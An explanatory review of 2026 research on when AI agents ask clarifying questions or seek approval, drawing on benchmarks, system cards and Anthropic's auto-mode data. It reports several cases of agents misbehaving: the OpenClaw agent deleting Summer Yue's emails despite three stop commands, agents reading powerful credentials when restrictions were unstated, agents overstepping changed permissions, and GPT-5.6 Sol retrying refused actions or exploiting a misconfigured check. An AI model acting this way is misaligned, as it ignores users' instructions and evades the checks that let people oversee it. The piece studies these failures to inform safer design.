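The agents tested in 2026 asked too little, even when told to ask rather than guess. The most detailed evidence comes from iPrefBench, the phone test that includes the request to book "my usual restaurant". Ning and colleagues published it in October 2026. It contains 130 requests from one invented user, Jordan Avery, whose simulated iPhone has 26 apps. Before each task, the agent reads a log of 3,051 past events, such as restaurant bookings, messages and bike rides. The agent can infer some of the details missing from the requests from this log, but only Avery can supply the rest, and 76 of the requests lack at least one detail of that second kind.

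The agent can send Avery a question at any point, and a language model writes Avery's reply. Where possible, the human reviewers chose answers that differed from the apps' default values, so an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the defaults unchanged.

### Recall and precision

Ning and colleagues score an agent's questions with two fractions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the agent asked about}}{\text{all ask-only details}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{ask-only details the agent asked about}}{\text{all its requests for information}}$$

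Suppose the agent responds to the restaurant request by asking which restaurant Avery means and what time to book. The two ask-only details are the time and the party size, and the agent asked for only one of them, so its recall is 50%. The log already showed which restaurant Avery meant, so only one of the agent's two questions was necessary and its precision is also 50%. An agent that asks about everything would have perfect recall but poor precision.

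| Agent | Tasks completed | Required actions done | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
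| Qwen 3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | 26.2% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required actions but completed only 47.7% of the tasks, because a task counts as complete only if every action and personal detail is right. For example, booking the right restaurant for the wrong number of people counts as a failure.

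The percentages imply that the 130 tasks contained 113 ask-only details. Claude Opus 5 missed 63 of them and asked about the other 50, and it also made 26 unnecessary requests. The agents' main difficulty was recognising that a question was necessary, rather than wording it. A language model graded each message for clarity and for whether the user could answer it, and nearly all of them passed.

### Silent guesses and silent defaults

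Ning and colleagues reviewed by hand every task that Claude Sonnet 5 (79 tasks) and Qwen 3.8-27B (96 tasks) failed. They found at least one of four errors about what Avery wanted in 89% of Claude's failures and 84% of Qwen's.

| | The agent never considers the detail | The agent considers it but gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knows it | **Silent default:** books a trip on the dates the app has filled in | **Silent guess:** takes a ride "with friends" to mean four people at most, when there are five |
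| The log shows it | **Missed inference:** books a Japanese pub without the bar seat the user usually chooses there | **Wrong inference:** records a run as the "usual morning workout", when the user switched to cycling a month ago |

An agent that makes a silent guess has noticed that it lacks information, so a better rule for judging when a question is worth asking could help it. In its written reasoning, Qwen often considered asking Avery and then settled on a guess. A better rule can't prevent a silent default, because the agent has not identified the travel dates as something it is unsure about.

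An agent that guesses could at least tell the user what it assumed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three groups, depending on whether the agent asks, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. If Avery's agent said "I've booked a car for four", Avery could correct the mistake before the car arrives. When a ride is easy to change, stating the assumption may be better than asking.

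Some guesses turn out to be right. Kimi K3 asked about 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of them right. The two averages weight tasks differently, but its questions could still account for at most about 24%. The rest must have been guesses, although the reviewers had tried to make guessing fail.

*EA-Bench* (Xu, Wan and Zhao, 2026) measured such successes directly by giving nine models office tasks with missing, conflicting or distracting information. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successful results rested on facts that the agent had never established. This figure includes some cases where the agent had failed to read a relevant file rather than failed to ask. Still, success rates make agents look better informed about their users than they are, and a user who gets the right result has no reason to check the next one.

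### More questions or more history

Ning and colleagues tried two ways of improving the agents. One added a separate phase before the agent acted, in which it had to compare the request with the log, list what was still unclear and ask about it.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | With question phase | Qwen 3.8-27B | With question phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
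| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Requests for information (implied) | 48 | 226 | 34 | 128 |

Claude Sonnet 5 completed 19 more tasks but made 178 more requests, about nine per additional task. Its unnecessary requests rose from 19 to 130, an average of one per task. The extra requests would be worthwhile for a non-refundable flight but probably not for a playlist. The fall in precision may also exaggerate the nuisance, since some of the requests counted as unnecessary would be reasonable with a real person's unedited record.

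Even with the question phase, Claude Sonnet 5 failed nearly half the tasks. Its score on details it could learn only by asking rose to 82%, but its score on details it could infer stayed at about 74%. A user could answer two questions about a booking and still find that the agent had ignored a preference visible in the log.

The other approach varied how much of the log the agent could see. Qwen 3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the request. The full log brought no further improvement. With more history, agents also asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they didn't get better at identifying what was still unknown, and Qwen's recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. A long record may lead an agent to assume that past behaviour shows what the person wants this time. If so, giving agents more memory could make them guess more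 often without asking.

An instruction to ask can have a much larger effect when the agent has little else to work out. *τ-Rec-Books* (2026) tests agents that recommend books. In tasks where they had to ask for some of the reader's requirements, most failures came from agents that asked nothing or never asked about one of the requirements. Telling them to ask raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 59 percentage points and brought every agent's to at least 93%. Agents can evidently ask for missing requirements when told to, but they have more trouble telling which questions they can leave out.

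### Obstacles prompt questions

In 13 of the iPrefBench tasks, the option Avery prefers is unavailable. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in these tasks, though they still made some odd choices. When a shop had run out of ribeye steak, one agent tried ten different searches for it instead of asking what Avery would accept. (Avery wanted a New York strip.)

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, July 2026) found a similar pattern among agents that use simulated apps for shopping, email, payments and music. Of its 516 tasks, 102 contain an unclear request, such as returning "the shirt" when the user has bought several. Another 102 contain an impossible request, such as exchanging the shirt for a size that is out of stock, and 102 require the agent to get confirmation, for example because the price has risen. The remaining 210 combine these problems. An agent succeeds only if it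 leaves the apps in the right state and has asked every necessary question.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, at 48.6%, and GPT-5.5 reached 41.8%. To see how much of the difficulty came from asking questions, Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 in two other settings, one where the user refused to answer and one where all the missing information was supplied at the start.

| GPT-5.5's success rate | Normal test | User refuses to answer | Information supplied |
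|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requests | 38.2% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Impossible requests | 61.8% | 8.8% | 80.4% |
| Confirmation | 58.8% | 22.6% | 76.5% |
| Combinations | 25.7% | 4.3% | 75.2% |
| All tasks | 41.8% | 12.8% | 78.1% |

The rise from 41.8% to 78.1% slightly overstates the benefit of better questions, because an agent given the missing information doesn't have to ask for it or notice that the request was incomplete. But GPT-5.5 could do most of these tasks once it knew what the user wanted.

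Among the tasks with a single problem, unclear requests caused the largest loss. GPT-5.5 asked 51% of the necessary questions when the request was unclear, compared with 80% when it was impossible. An impossible request usually produces an error message or an empty search that the agent has to deal with, but an agent can act on an unclear request and return the wrong shirt without seeing any error.

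On confirmation tasks alone, Qwen 3.7 Max had the highest success rate, at 67.7%, followed by GLM 5.1 (66.7%), Claude Opus 4.7 (60.8%) and GPT-5.5 (58.8%). These scores are higher than the best score for unclear requests (50%), but they don't show that agents recognise risky actions, because in the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the user's instruction says when to confirm. One user is buying things for a forgetful brother and tells the agent to confirm if the money he sent doesn't match the total price. The agent only has to compare two sums and remember the instruction, yet even the best model failed about a third of the confirmation tasks. No model handled all three versions correctly in more than 41.2% of scenarios.

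Agents can also fail after the user answers. GPT-5.5 failed almost a quarter of the confirmation tasks even when it had the information. Chen and colleagues saw agents receive a helpful reply and then forget an earlier requirement, or ask several questions in one message and match the answers to the wrong questions. Asking about the day and the airport together saves the user an interruption, but it only helps if the agent doesn't mix up the two answers.

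### Restrictions nobody mentioned

Agents are least likely to ask about restrictions on how they may do a task. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AM-BENCH* in October 2026 with 48 computing tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder. They blurred or removed one part of the instructions at a time: the goal, the context needed to reach it, or the restrictions. Their 20,160 runs combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees.

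| Missing from the instructions | Agent asks | Finishes the task | Obeys the restrictions | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Restrictions | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents could make little progress, and they asked in about a third of runs. Without the restrictions, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions but hardly ever obeyed the rules they hadn't seen. For example, an agent creating online storage read the account's most powerful credentials in all three runs without the restrictions, and in none of the three with full instructions.

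The 4.7% figure is a harsh score, since nobody can reliably follow an unstated rule and the researchers had deliberately made forbidden tools available. How often agents asked is more informative. Even when the instructions mentioned the restrictions but left their scope unclear, agents asked in only 5.8% of runs. Personal agents face the same difficulty with norms. A booking app lets an agent hold tables at three restaurants, so the agent may never think to ask whether the user would mind.

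Huang and colleagues gave no replies to the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. They estimated that complete answers to every question would have raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when restrictions were missing, because the agents had so rarely asked about restrictions.

Scores reported for "Claude" or "GPT" also partly reflect the harness, the software around the model. Averaged over the incomplete instructions, agents in a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, while the same five models averaged between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Chen and colleagues found a comparable difference in overall success. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 48.6% of their tasks when it acted by writing code, and on 27.3% when it called the apps' functions one at a time.

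### Do newer models ask better questions?

Companies have released stronger models since these tests, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. I found no published scores for these three on iPrefBench or AppWorld-UL, but other tests from November 2026 include them.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares the first plans models make when given all the facts of a planning problem with those they make when they must ask for the hidden ones. It scores plans by loss, so lower is better. Losses ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 with all the facts and from 0.60 to 0.98 when the models had to ask. For every model, failing to find out the facts added more to the loss than failing to solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, still made a first plan that was impossible to carry out on 58% of tasks when it had to ask. On easy problems, its loss was zero with the facts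 and 0.18 when it had to ask.

*EverydayBench* (2026) tested all three newer models on everyday digital work. They lost some points for results that met the request as written but missed something the user needed, for instance because the model hadn't checked what else the user's plan depended on.

*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, tested models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra on 169 tasks built from the task writers' own ChatGPT conversations, files and circumstances. Scores have risen since GPT-5.2, but the models often miss key information in personal conversations. The tasks supply everything the agent needs, so they don't measure whether it knows when to ask. But the results suggest that the inference errors in Jordan Avery's tasks did not occur only because the log was invented.

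These tests differ too much from the earlier ones to show how far agents have improved, but they do show that the problem has persisted through at least one generation of stronger models.

### Training agents to ask

Most models are trained to complete tasks, which need not teach them when a question is useful. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model had to work out which object a user meant. Without special training, it answered correctly 78.2% of the time when it could ask questions, slightly less often than when it never asked (79.2%). Most of its questions were offers to help with something else, such as adding an item to the cart. Training on examples of good dialogues raised its average reward, which counts correct answers and subtracts a penalty for questions, from 0.49 to 0.92. The best reinforcement learning method reached 0.94 and was better at judging when to stop asking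 in cases that needed three questions.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompts alone made models either ask about every request or ask questions too vague to help. They therefore reward two skills separately. One reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous in the first place. The other measures how much the user's reply helps a second, unchanging model to predict the right answer $y^*$:

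$$\text{gain} = \log P(y^* \mid \text{dialogue with the reply}) - \log P(y^* \mid \text{dialogue without it})$$

If a reply raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If the probability stays at 0.2, the gain is zero. The method requires the right answer during training, which is easy to get for a factual question and much harder for a person's values.

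*CLEAT* (2026) also trains both decisions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague or complete. Some other methods asked about vague instructions equally often but were much less accurate at judging whether to ask, so a designer can't rely on the rate of asking alone.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made the reward depend partly on the user's effort. They took precise requests about software and research, had a language model make them vague, and trained a 36-billion-parameter model to complete them with the help of a simulated user. The agent earned up to 1 point for the task itself, and another 0.05 if the original, precise request contained the answers to all its questions. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer, and 0.5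 for each one that would require the user to do extra work, such as reading through code. A question that required extra work was therefore worth asking only if it raised the expected task score by roughly half a point.

The agent that Sun and colleagues trained learned to ask when a request was vague. When the task was to find the relevant part of a program, the share of vague requests it asked about rose from 50% to 100%, while it still rarely asked about precise ones. The share of sessions that required little effort from the simulated user rose from 44% to 76%. Without the reward for saving effort, that share fell to 38%, and the agent increasingly asked the user to do its work. The simulated users also had preferences about the questions, such as wanting them all at the beginning, and the agent learned to follow even some preferences it hadn't seen in training.

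### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these results depend on language models that play the user. Ning and colleagues checked whether their simulated users stuck to the facts and found three faulty replies in 89 exchanges. Chen and colleagues did the same check and found four in 312. Using a different model as the user changed GPT-5.5's success rate on AppWorld-UL only moderately, to between 39.2% and 44.5%.

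Claude Sonnet 5 is one of the agents tested in iPrefBench, and it also plays Avery and judges the results. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) warns about the same arrangement in one of its own runs, where GPT-6 Luna had every role. iPrefBench's judging seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 97% of the verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, and Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed with 96%. But Ning and colleagues report no test with a different model as Avery.

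These checks show that the simulated users follow their scripts, but not that people behave like the scripts. Xu and colleagues accept this limit for their own test, citing 2026 work by Seshadri and colleagues that found simulated users to be unreliable substitutes for people. Avery replies at once, knows the answer to every necessary question, doesn't tire of unnecessary ones and never volunteers anything. A real user who is asked "What time?" may well say "Half past seven, and there'll be four of us", which would give the party size to an agent that had forgotten to ask for it. So the scores could understate how well agents do with talkative users and overstate how well they do with users who leave messages unread.

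Sun and colleagues tested their agent with 33 participants who had programming experience. The participants worked through 100 software problems with each of three agents and rated each agent out of 5.

| | Trained to ask | Same model before training | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.75 | 3.45 | 3.79 |
| Problems solved | 71% | 70% | 85% |

The trained agent solved far fewer problems than GPT-5 but earned almost the same rating, which suggests that people valued its questions. It asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number was about right in 79% of sessions. But it asked more questions that took real effort to answer than the other two agents did, although such questions had been almost absent in the simulation. Some participants complained of generic questions, or of an agent that kept asking for details they couldn't supply. Participants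 also had an easier job than most users because the screen showed them the full problem and a correct solution, so they could look up answers that someone with a real request would have had to work out.

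## Does asking for confirmation protect the person?

The agents that worked for Jordan Avery often failed to ask because they hadn't noticed that they were missing anything. A developer can make an agent ask even when it sees no need to, for example by requiring the user's approval before every payment. This gives the user a last chance to catch a wrong estimate of what they want, provided that the agent waits for an answer and the user checks the payment before approving it.

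### What each design can catch

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a birthday dinner for six. The agent has to pick a restaurant, pay a £60 deposit and message the guests. It could ask the user to approve each step, a batch of prepared steps such as all the messages, or a plan before it starts. It could ask only about steps above some level of cost or risk. Or it could do everything, tell the user, and offer to undo it.

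| The user approves | Errors the user can catch | Errors that get past |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | A wrong detail in one step, such as the date | Steps that look fine singly but not together, such as deposits at three restaurants |
| A batch | A pattern across steps, such as a guest with no invitation | One bad item in a long list |
| A plan | A misunderstood goal, such as a party when the user wanted a quiet meal | Departures from the plan and details the agent settles later |
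| Only costly or risky steps | A large or dangerous mistake | Small steps that add up, and harms the threshold doesn't measure, such as a tactless message |
| Nothing in advance, with notice and undo | Mistakes the user spots in time | Anything irreversible, such as telling the guest of honour about a surprise |

None of these designs shows the user what the agent left out. An agent that wrongly believes its user wants cheap meals may ask, "Book a table at £18 a head?" and not mention that the restaurant is 40 minutes away. The user may well say yes, because the agent chose what to mention using the same mistaken estimate that the question should help correct. Software can reduce this problem by showing the same facts for every booking, including travel time and the cancellation fee, whether or not the agent considers them relevant.

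A prompt is worth showing if it prevents more harm than it costs in attention. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is wrong, $v$ the probability that the user would spot this and refuse, $L$ the loss that a refusal avoids, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. Leaving aside good actions that the user refuses by mistake, the benefit is

$$p\,v\,L - c$$

In the earlier example of the non-refundable flight home, the agent had a 20% chance of choosing the wrong day, which would lose the user 30 points. A confirmation prompt that itself loses the user 2 points still leaves them 4 points better off on average if they spot every mistake. If they spot fewer than a third of the mistakes, they would be better off without the prompt.

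### What developers make their agents confirm

Developers mostly use thresholds to decide when an agent should ask. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a safety document for a web-browsing agent released in January 2025, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions as one of its protections, partly because some mistakes are hard to reverse. In May 2025 OpenAI described a newer version that refused the riskiest tasks, asked before finalising transactions, and required the user to watch while it worked on sites such as email.

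OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent meant to ask for confirmation before actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. In tests, the agent asked before 91.0% of the relevant actions. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were measurement errors. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and changes to who can see a document, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

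The difference between 91% and 99.9% grows over a long task. If an agent has ten actions to confirm and a 91% chance of confirming each, independent of the others, it confirms all ten only 39% of the time. At 99.9%, it confirms all ten 99% of the time. Like recall in iPrefBench, these scores do not account for unnecessary requests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to pause for approval. OpenAI tested the models in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and easily confused files made mistakes more likely, though each task had a safe solution.

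| Share of tests with this outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leaks of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented about four fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions and over a third of GPT-6 Astra's. It didn't reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a purchase is an obvious moment to pause, while an agent can leak private data in an ordinary-looking message. OpenAI designed the later tests to provoke failures, so the 4.3% doesn't show that agents have got worse since 2025.

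Approval can also go out of date. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, always-on personal agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. It tested them on tasks in which the user's permission or the scope of the work changed partway through. The agents adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 with an explicit change of permission. They did less well when they had to infer the new limits. With five other tasks between the first and the last, they overstepped in 8.6% of samples, and with ten in between, in 19.7%. None of these breaches was severe, and typically an agent carried information from one task into an unrelated one.

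Anthropic has moved away from asking users for approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August a second model would check actions instead, unless the user chose otherwise. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps, extending the change well beyond programmers.

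According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files freely. It can also edit files in the current project, since users can review those changes in its version history. The checking model examines most other actions, such as running commands and fetching web pages. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

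### The inbox that OpenClaw wouldn't leave alone

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected it to her email. In posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit. The condensed version left out her instruction to wait.

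A screenshot shows the agent preparing to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, Yue told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't halt it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. Yue describes the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox but gives no number. The headline of 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* implies that the agent deleted everything, but the article opens with her scrambling to stop it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but an AI system wrote that summary, and the posts Willison quotes don't support the figure. The agent probably deleted some emails,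 but nobody appears to have published a reliable count. The lasting loss may have been small, since people can usually recover messages from the trash.

### Instructions and enforced approval

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media, but anyone could easily make it. Her instruction was a sentence in a conversation, so it could protect her only if the agent still had it, understood it and applied it before every command. Her messages telling the agent to stop had the same weakness.

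An enforced approval step is part of the software that carries out the agent's commands. A mail program could let the agent read and label messages, but delete nothing until the user had seen a list and pressed a button. Even if the agent lost the instruction entirely, it could not delete anything without that approval. A stop button that cut off the agent's access would work the same way.

OpenAI's confirmation policy lies between the two. The model receives the policy as text, so it must still recognise when an action falls under it. But OpenAI trains the model to follow the policy, and gives the policy higher priority in dots than in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's testers tried telling a dot never to ask permission, and the agents handled these scenarios acceptably after OpenAI revised the policy.

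Enforcement works only if it covers every way to get the same result. A rule that requires approval for deleting files is of little use if the agent can run any Python program without approval, since the program could delete them. Many Claude Code users had set up rules that let Python run this way for convenience, and auto mode now suspends those rules. Agents also sometimes try to get past a refusal. OpenAI tested what its models do after Auto-review, an automated check in Codex, has refused an action. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured check. GPT-6 Astra did not try to get past the refusal in any run.

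Even a perfect gate opens when the user says yes, so its value depends on how carefully people answer.

### How often do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and an earlier post put the figure at 93%. A perfectly careful user would approve 97% if 97 of every 100 commands were harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading the prompts. To judge whether the prompts protect users, we need to know how often they refuse the commands they ought to refuse.

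Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
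|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than auto mode alone. The approvals also gave very little information about whether a command was dangerous. Suppose one command in ten is dangerous, and people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. A user's approval then lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

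These people weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than users with real files at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its automated check beats manual approval. But its other evidence also favors the automated check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

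One objection to frequent prompts is that they train people to click yes. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits the objection, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, and testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. The early figure is more troubling, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands before they had much chance to tire, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that a test environment was safe.

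People also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed all permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. Adding prompts to protect users may therefore lead some of them to choose a setting with no protection.

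If people checked flights as badly as the testers checked commands, confirming the flight home would save 0.8 points on average but lose 2. People may well do better with flights, since most can tell a Friday flight from a Saturday one more easily than they can read a shell command.

### How much do people want to approve?

People can care about being asked for approval even when asking prevents no error. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 students and professionals familiar with AI agents to read logs covering a week of an agent's work. In one scenario, a language student tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day two the agent asks first. On day four it adds a session without asking and reports it afterward. The session is useful and doesn't conflict with anything.

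Across the logs, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent stopped respecting the user's wishes about approval, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent began respecting them again. In the logs with a single lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the final action as entirely suitable (4.71). Language models that judged agents' trustworthiness were much more tolerant of such lapses, so developers who rely on them for testing may miss the problem.

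The participants were reading about someone else's agent, and the user in the log repeats the request on day three, which makes the breach hard to overlook. A real user might forgive a helpful calendar entry or not notice it. Still, the result counts against acting first and offering to undo it later when the user has asked to be consulted beforehand.

Posts by OpenClaw users show why people may want control over an agent and still resent its requests for confirmation. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts by the value at stake and whether the agent had served it. They distinguish three kinds of oversight. A gate is a limit the user sets once, such as "nothing sends without a human". A record lets the user check the work afterwards. A request needs an answer while the agent is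 working. Users were content with gates and records, but complained about requests to confirm steps they had already approved and requests they couldn't answer. One person's agent ran on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared.

In posts about human oversight, the value at stake was met 67.7% of the time. When the main outcome was the work of supervising the agent, it was met 29.4% of the time. The second figure needs some caution, because people who write about the effort of supervision are usually complaining about it. Reddit users who install an experimental agent also aren't typical.

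People's willingness to delegate also depends on the kind of task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI to judge nine scenarios, each from a different area of life. Participants were more willing to delegate communication and travel than professional work or physical and mental health. When answering in their own words, many favoured having the agent do much of the work while a person keeps the final say, which the researchers call bounded autonomy.

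Developers' thresholds only partly match these wishes. Communication was among the tasks people most wanted to automate, yet OpenAI's agents must stop before sending certain messages. This is consistent with people's wishes if they want an agent to write the message but let them send it. A threshold based only on money would be a worse match, because it would let an agent change the time of someone's medication without asking, since the change costs nothing.

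People also differ, and an agent could adapt to each user. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, defined 31 settings for how users like to interact, including how often they want to confirm. A language model played users who never stated these preferences but showed them in how they wrote. Agents that adapted scored an average of 7.6% higher on user experience, with gains from 3.6% to 11.6% across the four models tested. Other language models gave the scores, but their agreement with people's ratings ranged from moderate to good.

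However, a pleasant interaction is not necessarily safe. An agent that infers how often to ask faces the same ambiguity as one that infers what to book. A user who approves 50 prompts, each within a second, may trust the agent, be in a hurry, or have stopped reading. A user who trusts the agent would like fewer prompts, while one who has stopped reading most needs some other protection. The agent could avoid guessing by asking the user once, in plain terms, which kinds of action it may take without asking.

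### Fewer prompts, clearer prompts and undo

One reply to the objection is that the agent should ask less often. Suppose an automated check flags 83% of dangerous actions and the user sees only those. If the user refuses 17% of them, as the testers did early on, the check and the user together stop about 14% of dangerous actions. That is nearly three times the 5% that tired testers stopped, but blocking every flagged action would stop 83%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the check, and a rested user adds little unless the prompts also become easier to judge.

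The 83% comes from Anthropic, whose checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A check that can identify dangerous actions can often decide without the user, but only the user can settle a doubt about what they meant, so an interruption is most useful then. Asking "Should I also delete the shared copies?" would do more good than another request to approve a command.

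A second reply is to make the prompts clearer. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more closely, but plans may also contain more to object to, and rejecting a plan is a normal way of asking for changes. A fair test would plant the same mistake in a command, a summary and a plan, and count how many people caught it in each.

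An agent that writes the summary can also mislead the user. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the checking model so that they can't sway it toward approval. People need similar protection. "Tidy up old newsletters?" sounds harmless, but "Delete 1,214 messages, including 31 from people you have replied to" gives the user a reason to stop. Ordinary software can count the messages and look up the senders without relying on the agent's description.

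The third reply is to make actions reversible, which protects even people who don't read prompts. If Yue's agent could only have moved mail into a folder that kept it for a month, she could have restored all of it. Users must still notice the mistake before the month is up, and a daily summary may work better for this than a stream of alerts. Oh and colleagues found that in 97.8% of responses, people accepted work done overnight even if it needed correcting the next morning, while in only 26.7% did they accept correct work that competed with what they were doing.

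Some actions can't be undone, particularly those that affect other people. A colleague will still remember a tactless message after an apology. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* sensibly lets auto mode handle all of his own coding but returns to approving each step when Claude reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. For the birthday dinner, the agent could compare restaurants and hold one table that it can release without charge. It would then ask for approval before paying the deposit or writing to the guests, so the user would have two prompts to read.

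## Does a person's answer settle what they value?

When a user approves an action or answers a question, the agent learns what they accepted or said at that moment, which may differ from what they find important. Suppose a user tells their agent on Sunday, "Help me save money", but then orders a £15 takeaway four evenings a week, which comes to £260 a month. On Thursday, tired after work, the user asks for the usual curry. Researchers disagree about what the agent should go by here.

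### Four things an agent could track

The agent could go by the user's revealed preferences, which is what economists call the preferences that best explain someone's behaviour. The argument for this is that people have to give something up when they make a choice, but not when they state a good intention. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites research going back to 1934 on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. On this view the user prefers curry to savings, and the agent should order it. But Li also points out that circumstances limit people's choices. The user may order takeaways only because they get home too late to cook, and the agent can't tell from behaviour alone whether a choice reflects what the user wants, a mistake or an obstacle.

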